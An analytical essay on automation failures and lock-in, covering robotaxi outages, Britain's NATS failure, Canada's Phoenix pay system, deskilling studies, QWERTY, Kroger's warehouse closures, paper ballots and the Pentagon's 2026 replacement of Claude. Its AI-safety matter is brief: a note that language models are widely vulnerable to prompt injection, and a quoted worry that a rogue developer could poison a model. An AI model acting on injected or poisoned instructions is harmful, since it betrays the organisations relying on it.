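Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and labelled them as speculation. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless links, or the cars might have rejected the assistants' recommendations. Waymo has not confirmed either. He also suggested that the system for sorting and assigning requests couldn't cope with so many, which is closer to Waymo's explanation. Smith noticed in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants may have to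 free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their software treats each car separately.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It began giving cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and update its training for first responders.

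Reducing requests is a sensible way to shorten the queue. In the invented example, they would have to fall by 70% before ten assistants could keep up. But each request that Waymo eliminates leaves a decision that no person checks. That is worthwhile if the cars handle dark junctions well, but not if the assistants were catching mistakes.

### Wuhan, March 2026

On 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later said nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy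 traffic and called the police.

One passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. He told Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Another passenger pressed the SOS button, spoke to someone within seconds and got out, according to the Chinese financial site FintecDaily (2026).

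The only official explanation is a "system failure", which the police gave while they were still investigating. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. A July commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) states as fact that the cars lost their connection and stopped as a safety measure, but names no source. A lost connection fits the recorded message and the simultaneous stopping of so many cars, but it remains unconfirmed. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

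If the cars did lose contact with their remote assistants, hiring more assistants would not have helped. In June, China completed a draft national standard that, according to ifeng, requires automated vehicles to handle on their own any unstable communications or failure of remote help.

China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars, start pilot projects or expand to more cities. Reuters could not verify the report (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). Some cities gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026).

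Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stopped for about four months. ifeng reported that it was available again in three districts by early August. Presumably the city could go without it for that long because people still had ordinary taxis, buses and the metro. Later that month, Apollo Go updated its user terms to list network failures and power cuts among the risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

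### Britain's air-traffic failure

An independent panel has published a far more detailed account of a failure on 28 August 2023 at NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air-traffic control. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight plan that conventional software could not process.

The software works out which part of each route lies in British airspace and sends the details to controllers. The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, included the waypoint code DVL, which stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota but is also the code for Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before it had entered. It then shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup system ran the same software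 on the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

The software processed 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times. By hand, staff could process about 60, roughly 8% as many. The main control centre, Swanwick, had only seven terminals for manual entry, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. A second centre also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter a full plan. At 60 plans an hour across all seven terminals, each plan took about seven minutes, so matching the software would have required more than 80 terminals.

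NATS's system also held flight data for only the next four hours, and that data grew less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route. Staff therefore spent most of their effort updating flights already in the air, and NATS had to restrict departures. At 11:00 it limited traffic to 360 flights an hour, and by 13:00 it had cut the limit to 30.

The people who could fix the fault were hard to reach. It was a public holiday, and the engineer on call had to travel to the site to restart the system, which took an hour and a half. Colleagues did not contact a more senior expert for over three hours, or the manufacturer for over four. The manufacturer believes it found the solution within half an hour of being contacted. Automatic processing resumed almost six hours after the failure.

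The panel asked whether NATS should keep enough people to do the work by hand. NATS replied that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to provide 80% of the software's capacity during the seven busiest months. It also warned that so much manual entry would cause more errors. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified the plan.

The figures support that judgement. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. Even if the extra staff had prevented all the losses, they would have paid for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years.

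The panel preferred to shorten failures, and recommended matching on-site engineering staffing to how busy the airspace was. Better software could also have limited the manual work. NATS found in 2024 that an earlier version of the program contained a check that would have sent this one plan to a person while the program continued processing the rest. The supplier left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021.

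### Canada's Phoenix pay system

NATS had never employed enough people to process every flight plan by hand. Canada's government had enough people to run its payroll but cut their numbers before it had a working replacement.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2017) counted about 2,000 pay advisers across 101 departments and agencies. They processed changes such as overtime and parental leave, and corrected mistakes. In 2012, the government began moving the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. By early 2016, it had eliminated about 1,200 adviser positions in those departments and agencies and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at the centre.

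Those 46 organisations employed about 70% of the government's 290,000 workers, or roughly 203,000 people, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems*. Each adviser therefore looked after about 170 employees before the change and about 440 afterwards. Some experience was probably also lost, since advisers who did not move to Miramichi could not bring their knowledge of the old departments with them.

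The government expected new software, Phoenix, to make up the difference. The whole programme was supposed to save $70 million a year (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018). Phoenix went live in 2016 even though the executives in charge knew it had significant problems. The project had no independent oversight, so no independent body told the responsible deputy minister that the software, the pay centre and the departments were all unready, according to the Office's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*.

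Phoenix paid some people too much, some too little and some nothing. These errors created extra work for advisers just after the government had cut their number. A year and a half later, more than 150,000 employees had unresolved pay problems worth half a billion dollars, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Phoenix issues will cost millions to fix*. The backlog has lasted almost a decade, and in September 2025 it contained more than 233,000 transactions and affected at least 133,000 employees, Global News reported.

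Keeping the old advisers until Phoenix had paid people correctly for a year would have cost the government at most about $70 million in delayed savings. Canada's Standing Senate Committee on National Finance later put the unplanned spending on Phoenix at about $2.2 billion. Better staffing would have let the government correct more errors as they appeared, though it would not have repaired the software. Denmark's tax administration made a similar mistake when it halved its debt-collection staff before EFI worked.

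### What colonoscopy studies show about lost skill

None of these failures shows whether people lose skill when a machine helps them, as Bainbridge predicted they would. The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Researchers can compare how often doctors find growths unaided before and after they get used to the software.

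Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

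The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may explain the decline in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres with more room for other patients. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if the centres had never installed AI. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

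Even on days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than before they had AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have made up for only part of what the doctors had lost. Alternatively, the heavier workload or some other change may have reduced detection both on days with AI and on days without it.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after the period with AI. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

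| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The inexperienced doctors gained many months of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

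The two studies may both be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors might regain lost skill once the AI is gone. The Polish situation is more like a sudden failure, when people lose a machine they have been using. The Norwegian result is more relevant to an organisation that plans to give up a machine permanently.

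*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which is fair. The evidence also covers only months of use in a single task. Neither study tested doctors who had gone years without unaided practice or who had trained with AI from the start, the groups Bainbridge worried about most.

### Lost skill and missing capacity

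A doctor whose detection rate has fallen can probably improve it with practice. Practice would have helped NATS much less, because the staff at its seven terminals already knew how to enter flight plans but had too many to enter.

If people can do *M* units of work an hour by hand and the machine normally does *V*, the share they can cover is

*M* / *V*

An organisation can reduce this share by increasing *V*, even if it keeps all its staff and their skills don't fade. Suppose ten clerks can process 100 applications a day, and new software allows their office to accept 1,000. If the software fails, the same ten clerks, as skilled as before, can cover only a tenth of the work. With Phoenix, the government instead reduced *M* while *V* stayed about the same. In Ocado's grid, *M* was close to zero from the day it opened because people can barely reach the stock.

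Retraining and drills can therefore restore a skill that people have lost, but they can't create capacity that never existed at the new scale. An organisation without that capacity has to pay for more people and tools, keep a reserve system, or accept that it will do less work during a failure. Doing less is often reasonable if the organisation has decided in advance which work comes first. NATS used its 8% mainly for aircraft already in the air and kept others on the ground, and nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure. A robotaxi company could plan to send its first rescue crews to passengers on elevated roads, who can't safely get out and walk.

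## Why is redesign hard to undo, and what has undoing it cost?

When the Phoenix pay system failed, Canada's government could not easily return to its old system because it had already cut many of the jobs that system relied on. Organisations can also all get stuck with a bad arrangement when each one's best choice depends on what the others have chosen, even if none of them has lost skills or scrapped machines.

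### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur set out the standard model of lock-in in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each has to choose at once because its old equipment has just worn out. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so each adoption makes the chosen technology slightly more valuable to the next adopter.

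Take an adopter who prefers B. Let *a* and *b* be what A and B are worth to this adopter when nobody else uses them, and let *s* be the gain from each earlier adopter. If *n*ᴬ people have already chosen A and *n*ᴮ have chosen B, A is worth *a* + *s* × *n*ᴬ and B is worth *b* + *s* × *n*ᴮ. The adopter will choose A, despite preferring B, once

*n*ᴬ − *n*ᴮ > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

Suppose some people's preference for B is worth 10 to them, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. The threshold is then a lead of 20 adopters for A, at which these people find the two technologies equally good. Once A leads by 21, even they choose A, so its lead can only grow.

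Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, as if by coin toss. If A's supporters have an equally strong preference, they give in when B leads by 21. One side is certain to give in eventually, on average after 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions, but chance decides which. If A's supporters held out until B led by 42, A would win two times in three.

In the model, a late correction is also expensive because the subsidy needed grows with A's lead. A subsidy that would have decided the outcome early on therefore has no effect later. To win back one person who prefers B, a government has to pay more than *s* times A's lead, minus 10. That threshold is 0.5 when A leads by 21, 40 when it leads by 100, and 490 when it leads by 1,000.

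In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur argued that the worse of two competing technologies can win. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces Arthur's figures for two technologies, A and B, in *Path Dependence*. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3 with every ten. Each newcomer picks A because it is worth more at the time, although B would have been the better technology after 30 adoptions.

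### Where the model fits

The agent protocol MCP fits Arthur's model fairly well. It is free to use, no single company owns it any longer, and a train company gets more from its MCP server as more assistants support the protocol. A rival protocol would have to be good enough to make up for all the assistants that could not use it. But adopters in Arthur's model choose once and keep their choice, whereas a company can support two protocols at once, as large retailers do for shopping agents.

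The 1983 model fits China's roadside equipment less well. In the model, only earlier adopters matter, but a city that equips its intersections is counting on cars that people will buy later. A government can also pay for the whole first wave of equipment, so it doesn't have to wait for separate buyers to build up a lead.

Warehouses hardly fit this pattern. A grocer with an Ocado grid is not much more tied to it because another grocer has one, and it can leave without persuading anyone else to. The building, the contract and the lack of staff who could do the work another way are what make leaving hard. Puffert calls durable equipment the most trivial source of path dependence, since the effect ends when the equipment wears out. But if the people who knew the old method have retired by then, going back may still be difficult.

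### The keyboard dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, an American inventor, rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. By the 1890s other designs had solved the jamming problem, some with a more sensible layout, but manufacturers were settling on QWERTY.

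David's explanation starts with typists. An office had little use for a typewriter without someone who could type on it, and touch typing had developed on QWERTY machines. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, which gave the next typist a reason to learn the same layout. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine had become cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

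In environment redesign, people usually adapt the place to the machine instead, but here too, whichever costs more to change tends to stay as it is. Once a city has installed thousands of roadside units, later cars will probably have to work with them.

David believed that QWERTY was much worse than a layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they wrote that several libraries had failed to find the Navy's report and that they got a copy from a group of Dvorak enthusiasts.

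The Navy's report was weak. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, while 18 who were given more practice on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the Navy compared single tests at the start and end for the Dvorak group, and averages of four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final speed, which made its improvement look smaller. Dvorak, who owned the patent, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

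A more careful government trial in the 1950s reached the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak layout as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who got extra training on QWERTY.

Puffert finds each side partly right. Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that switching would cost more than it would save. But they never answered David's point that typing schools taught touch typing only for QWERTY, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. QWERTY may well owe its dominance to historical events, though the resulting loss of efficiency is modest. The debate continues, and Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that David's article cemented misconceptions.

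Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting lock-in to an inferior product in experimental markets and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). Such experiments can test whether people coordinate on a better product, but they can't easily reproduce a scrapped storeroom or a workforce that left ten years ago.

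### When is lock-in a mistake?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis complain that people use evidence for weak claims about path dependence to support strong ones. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice limits later ones but does no harm. For example, a hospital that put up stickers for one make of robot may be happy with that make.

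Path dependence is second-degree when people regret an outcome they could not have foreseen. The engineer George Stephenson built early railways with the track width he knew from horse-drawn coal tramways, and more than half of the world's railways still use it. Puffert reports that many engineers would now choose a wider track but don't think the gain is worth the cost of conversion.

Third-degree path dependence means that people ended up with a worse option even though they knew, or could have known, of a better one that was available and worth its cost. Liebowitz and Margolis count only this degree as a market failure, and they think it is rare because someone who sees the better option can make money from it. In Arthur's example, an owner of technology B could pay early adopters to choose it, starting at 6 and falling to nothing by the twentieth adopter. If the values rise smoothly,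 the payments total about 63, which the owner could recover from later customers.

This is a good reply where somebody owns the better technology. Google could subsidise its shopping protocol this way, but a superior rival to MCP that nobody owned would have no such backer. The reply is weaker still for governments. When Australia's benefits office miscalculated people's debts, no business could have made a profit by setting up a more accurate one.

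### Collingridge's dilemma

Liebowitz and Margolis's second degree depends on what people could have known at the time, and knowledge tends to come late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this the basis of his "dilemma of control" in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car, which would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

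Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake does little damage before they fix it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that he also recommended keeping several options open. A system of many small units leaves more options open than one that depends on a few very large ones.

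In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy found a gap in the argument for keeping technology easy to correct. Keeping it correctable costs money, and someone who can't predict what will go wrong, or how badly, can't know how much to spend. Croy would settle for developing at least some easily corrected options alongside the others.

The objection is sound, but it matters less for environment redesign than for the car. A hospital can predict that dismissing its porters will make any fault in its delivery robots harder to recover from, and it can estimate the cost of going back to porters, without knowing which faults the robots will develop.

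### What a delay can cost

In an invented example, a group of hospitals moves its supplies into a storeroom laid out for robots. A flaw in the layout delays deliveries and costs £3 million a year. The storeroom has five years of use left, so leaving the flaw unfixed would cost £15 million.

If the porters still work there and their trolleys are in the basement, going back costs £8 million. The group should do it, because it would save £7 million.

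Now suppose the group discovers the flaw only after the porters have left and the trolleys have been sold, again with five years of use ahead. It has to spend another £6 million on hiring and training, £7 million on equipment and £4 million on running both systems during the changeover. Going back now costs £25 million, which is £10 million more than the flaw would cost, so the sensible decision is to put up with the flaw.

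If a flaw costs *h* a year for *t* years and reversal costs *K*, reversal pays when

*h* × *t* > *K*

If reversal costs £8 million, correcting a flaw is worthwhile over five years if the flaw costs more than £1.6 million a year. If reversal costs £25 million, the flaw has to cost more than £5 million a year. The group now tolerates flaws between those two annual figures that it would once have fixed.

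Tolerating it is not an error by Liebowitz and Margolis's definition, because no better option remains. If the group made an error, it did so when it let the porters go without accounting for the £17 million this could add to the cost of undoing the redesign.

The calculation also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose patients bear £2 million of the £3 million a year, in longer waits and missed treatment. The group then loses only £5 million over five years, so if it considers only its own budget, it will refuse to spend even the £8 million.

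### Kroger and Ocado

Kroger, the largest American grocery chain, agreed in 2018 to use Ocado's system. In November 2025 it announced that it would close three of its automated warehouses in January 2026 and record a charge of about $2.6 billion, as Mistry reported in *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*. The sites were in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. Kroger kept five others open and said it would monitor their performance, according to Transport Topics' *Kroger Closes 3 Automated Fulfillment Centers*. More than 1,000 people were expected to lose their jobs (Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B*).

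Most of the $2.6 billion probably reflected money Kroger had already spent on the warehouses, rather than a cost of leaving. An impairment charge is an accounting entry recording that assets are worth less than the company's books showed. Kroger could not have recovered the money by keeping the warehouses open. A charge of that size can still delay a decision, because managers have to announce it to shareholders.

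In December 2025, Ocado said that Kroger would pay it $350 million for closing the three sites and cancelling another planned for Charlotte, North Carolina. Kroger expected its new approach to add $400 million to its operating profit from online sales in the 2026 financial year, according to Retail Insight Network's *Kroger shuts three fulfilment centres*. At that rate, it would earn back the payment in less than eleven months. But the forecast also includes gains from greater use of delivery companies such as Instacart and DoorDash, so the closures alone would take longer to pay off.

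Kroger could fall back on its ordinary stores, which already had stock on shelves that people could reach. Its announcement, which Retail IT Insights (2025) published, describes a mixture of automated warehouses and stores, with deliveries in as little as 30 minutes. In Florida, however, Kroger had almost no stores when it entered the state and relied on its automated warehouse, so it could not transfer those customers to a nearby Kroger store.

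### The return to paper ballots

American elections went through a larger and slower reversal. After the dispute over Florida's punched-card ballots in 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002 and eventually gave the states more than $3 billion to improve their elections. Many counties bought touchscreen computers that stored votes only in electronic memory. Georgia installed them statewide in 2002 for about $54 million.

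These machines made counting easy and eliminated the smudged or half-punched ballots that had caused the trouble in Florida. They also removed the only record a voter could check, so in a recount officials could do little more than reread the machines' memory.

The weakness became obvious in Sarasota County, Florida, in November 2006, when the machines recorded no vote for Congress on about 18,000 ballots in a race decided by 369 votes. Federal investigators later tested the machines and found no fault, and many researchers blame a confusing screen layout. But without paper ballots, nobody could check what those voters had meant.

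Florida's legislature voted for paper ballots in 2007, and the state spent about $28 million to replace its touchscreens in time for the 2008 presidential election. Maryland passed a similar law that year but kept delaying the funding, and its voters did not use paper ballots statewide until 2016. Virginia moved fastest. In September 2017 its election board withdrew approval from the last paperless machines, and 22 cities and counties had to replace them within about two months, before an election for governor.

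Christopher Krebs, who led the federal agency responsible for election cybersecurity, put the share of votes with a paper record at 82% in 2016 and 95% in 2020. By 2024 it was about 98%, but Louisiana was still using paperless machines across the state.

In 2018 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, estimated that replacing all remaining paperless voting machines would cost between $130 million and $400 million. Congress provided $380 million for election security that year and another $425 million for 2020, though states could also spend the money on other things. Part of the replacement cost would have come anyway. Georgia, for example, would soon have needed new machines even if it had stayed paperless, because its machines were 17 years old when a federal judge barred the state from using them after 2019.

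Georgia paid about $107 million for its new system and did not fully return to ballots that people can read. Voters still use a touchscreen, which now prints their choices both in words and as a QR code. They can check the words, but the scanner counts the code, which they can't read. In 2024 the state legislature set a deadline of July 2026 to stop using these codes to count votes.

### Boeing's fuselage robots

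In 2015, Boeing began using robots to join the fuselage panels of the 777 airliner at its factory in Everett, Washington. The robots worked in pairs, one inside the fuselage and one outside, to drill holes and insert about 60,000 fasteners. They had trouble staying synchronized, and mechanics often had to finish the job by hand. Boeing gave up on these robots but continued to use automation.

In November 2019, The Seattle Times reported that Boeing was abandoning the robots. Mechanics would insert the fasteners themselves and drill the holes with machines that crawl along flexible tracks attached to the fuselage. Boeing had already used this method on its 787 airliner and still employed people who knew how to do it. The company did not report a separate charge for the change, so outsiders can't compare its cost with Kroger's.

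### What the reversals had in common

In most of these cases, an alternative was already in use nearby. Kroger had stores, Boeing had mechanics and a proven method, and the counties that gave up touchscreens could buy scanners that other counties had used for years. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, people still had other ways to travel. Where there was no alternative, as in Kroger's Florida business, undoing the redesign also meant giving up the service.

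These organisations could reverse their changes a part at a time. Kroger closed three warehouses out of eight, and elections changed county by county or state by state. Arthur's model helps explain why. A paper ballot in Virginia works just as well if Georgia has none, so no state had to wait for the others. A railway that changes its track width on its own, however, cuts itself off from its neighbours. Spain has kept its wider tracks partly because converting them would cost an estimated $5 billion, according to Puffert.

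People who reversed a redesign usually removed the part that had failed and kept the rest of the machinery, which cost less than returning to the old method would have. American counties still count most paper ballots by scanner, and Boeing's mechanics still use automated drills.

Someone also needed the authority to order the change and the money to pay for it. Maryland had the authority in 2007 but lacked the money for years. Kroger's managers had both, and they had good reason to act because they bore most of the losses from the unprofitable warehouses.

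These cases can't show how often organisations manage to undo a bad redesign. A closure produces a press release and a charge in the accounts, but an organisation that quietly tolerates a flaw may never record what it costs. Unreversed failures are therefore much harder to find, and a collection of known reversals will make reversal look easier than it is.

Historians have found one such failure in Britain's coal wagons. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in very small wagons, most of which belonged to collieries and other firms, not the railways. Puffert reports that the historian Peter Scott calculated that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law required them either to keep hauling those wagons or to compensate the owners.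 The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War. The case is still not settled, because another historian, Van Vleck, has argued that small wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries.

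## Does lock-in block later fixes to AI systems?

The owner of a faulty AI system has more remedies than a railway with small coal wagons, because the owner can update the model, replace it, narrow its permissions or switch it off. Redesigning the environment around the system affects each remedy differently, so an organisation may be able to switch to another model in an afternoon but be unable to operate for a week without any model.

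### Four fixes and what they need

In the hospital example, the scheduling software leaves urgent trips to distant wards until last. Suppose the robots make 200 trips a day, 20 of them urgent.

An update requires the fewest changes from the hospital, because the supplier corrects the model and the robots, door stickers and records stay as they are. But someone has to find a fix that works. Waymo updated its recalled cars within weeks in 2026, but some of its cars still drove into closed lanes that autumn. An update can also disrupt habits people formed around the old version. If nurses learned to mark every request as urgent because that was the only way to get a robot to the far wards, the corrected model will treat all 200 trips as urgent.

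The hospital also has to trust whoever supplies the update. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the US defence department's head of research and engineering, worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military.

To replace the model, the hospital needs another that does the job about as well and can connect to the same robots and records. Staff then have to learn where the new model goes wrong. Switching removes only the faults that the new model doesn't share. A hospital worried about prompt injection would gain little by changing suppliers, because language models in general are vulnerable to it.

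To narrow the software's permissions, the hospital would bar it from scheduling the 20 urgent trips a day and let it keep scheduling the other 180. This would require a software setting that separates the two kinds of trip, and enough porters for 20 trips a day. Switching the software off would require enough porters for all 200, along with trolleys and a delivery list that people can read. Narrowing permissions can therefore remain practical long after shutdown no longer is, provided the dangerous part of the work is small.

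### Changing supplier and doing without

A shared interface makes it much cheaper to replace an AI model. Suppose a company's AI agent does ten jobs, each through a custom connection that cost £20,000. Switching to another supplier's model would mean rebuilding all ten, for £200,000. If the company instead builds the connections on a shared protocol such as MCP, a new model can use them too, and the company pays mainly for testing.

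That frees the company from its supplier, but it also makes giving the agent more work easier. Suppose the number of jobs rises from ten to 50, and the people who used to do them move to other posts. The company can still replace the model easily, but switching it off now interrupts five times as many jobs, and fewer people remember how to do them.

Similarly, households in many countries can change electricity supplier by filling in a short form, but few could live without power for a month. Competition between suppliers gives households some protection against high prices and bad service, but none against a grid failure.

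### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

In 2026 the US defence department removed Anthropic's models from its systems, which tested whether an AI system already in use can be replaced. Anthropic had been the first AI company to meet the department's requirements for classified work, in late 2024. Until shortly before the removal order, its model Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Claude was mainly used to sift and summarise intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, a military data platform made by the software company Palantir.

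The dispute began because Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on using the software for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department chose to replace the model.

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). That deadline would have fallen on 27 August. In a memo dated 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. A second memo restarted the 180 days on 2 April, which moved it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's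 *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

Davies also allowed for exemptions. A unit could keep using Anthropic's tools for critical national-security work if it had "no viable alternative" and submitted a plan for reducing the risk, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

Difficulties appeared within weeks. *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the military was using Claude in the war on Iran, and that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving those operations to other tools. An adviser named Saunders, who had helped the military adopt chatbots, told reporters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. An official said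 staff were doing some of Claude's work by hand in Microsoft Excel, Air Force Times (2026) reported.

Staff also had to unlearn what they knew about Claude. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American she worried that in the first weeks with a new model, people would keep checking for Claude's usual mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

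The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors on 9 July to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Contractors had trouble even finding the software. Breaking Defense pointed out that software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought relies on Claude.

The department finished close to its final deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". In early October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that the department had replaced Claude with no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon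 has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that people who build applications for the military now choose among models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others.

The courts left the department free to do this. On 27 August a federal judge struck down the wider campaign against Anthropic but preserved the military's right to drop Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the supply-chain label a month later, with one judge dissenting.

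### How hard a test was it?

Replacing Claude took a little over seven months, much less than Saunders's estimate for certifying a new system. This was probably because the department kept systems such as Maven and changed only the model inside them. Kahn described Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software, with no connection to weapons. Little in the surrounding systems depended on Claude specifically, and a source close to Palantir called the swap itself simple.

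The claim that nothing suffered deserves caution, because Sankar's company sells Maven and Michael had led the department's negotiations with Anthropic. Michael said military users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok faster, but neither man gave figures for errors or delays during the changeover. The official who described the return to Excel was talking about the spring, before most of the replacements were ready, so both accounts may be true.

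The department also had unusual advantages. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department's classified networks, and Hegseth could give orders to everyone involved. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

Hegseth could order the removal of Anthropic's AI in one day, but carrying it out took until the autumn. Davies's March memo called the AI an "unacceptable supply chain risk", yet the military kept using it in a war while no other company's models were running on its classified systems. A dangerous fault, such as a tendency to misreport intelligence, would have been a harder test, because commanders would have had to choose between a faulty model and none.

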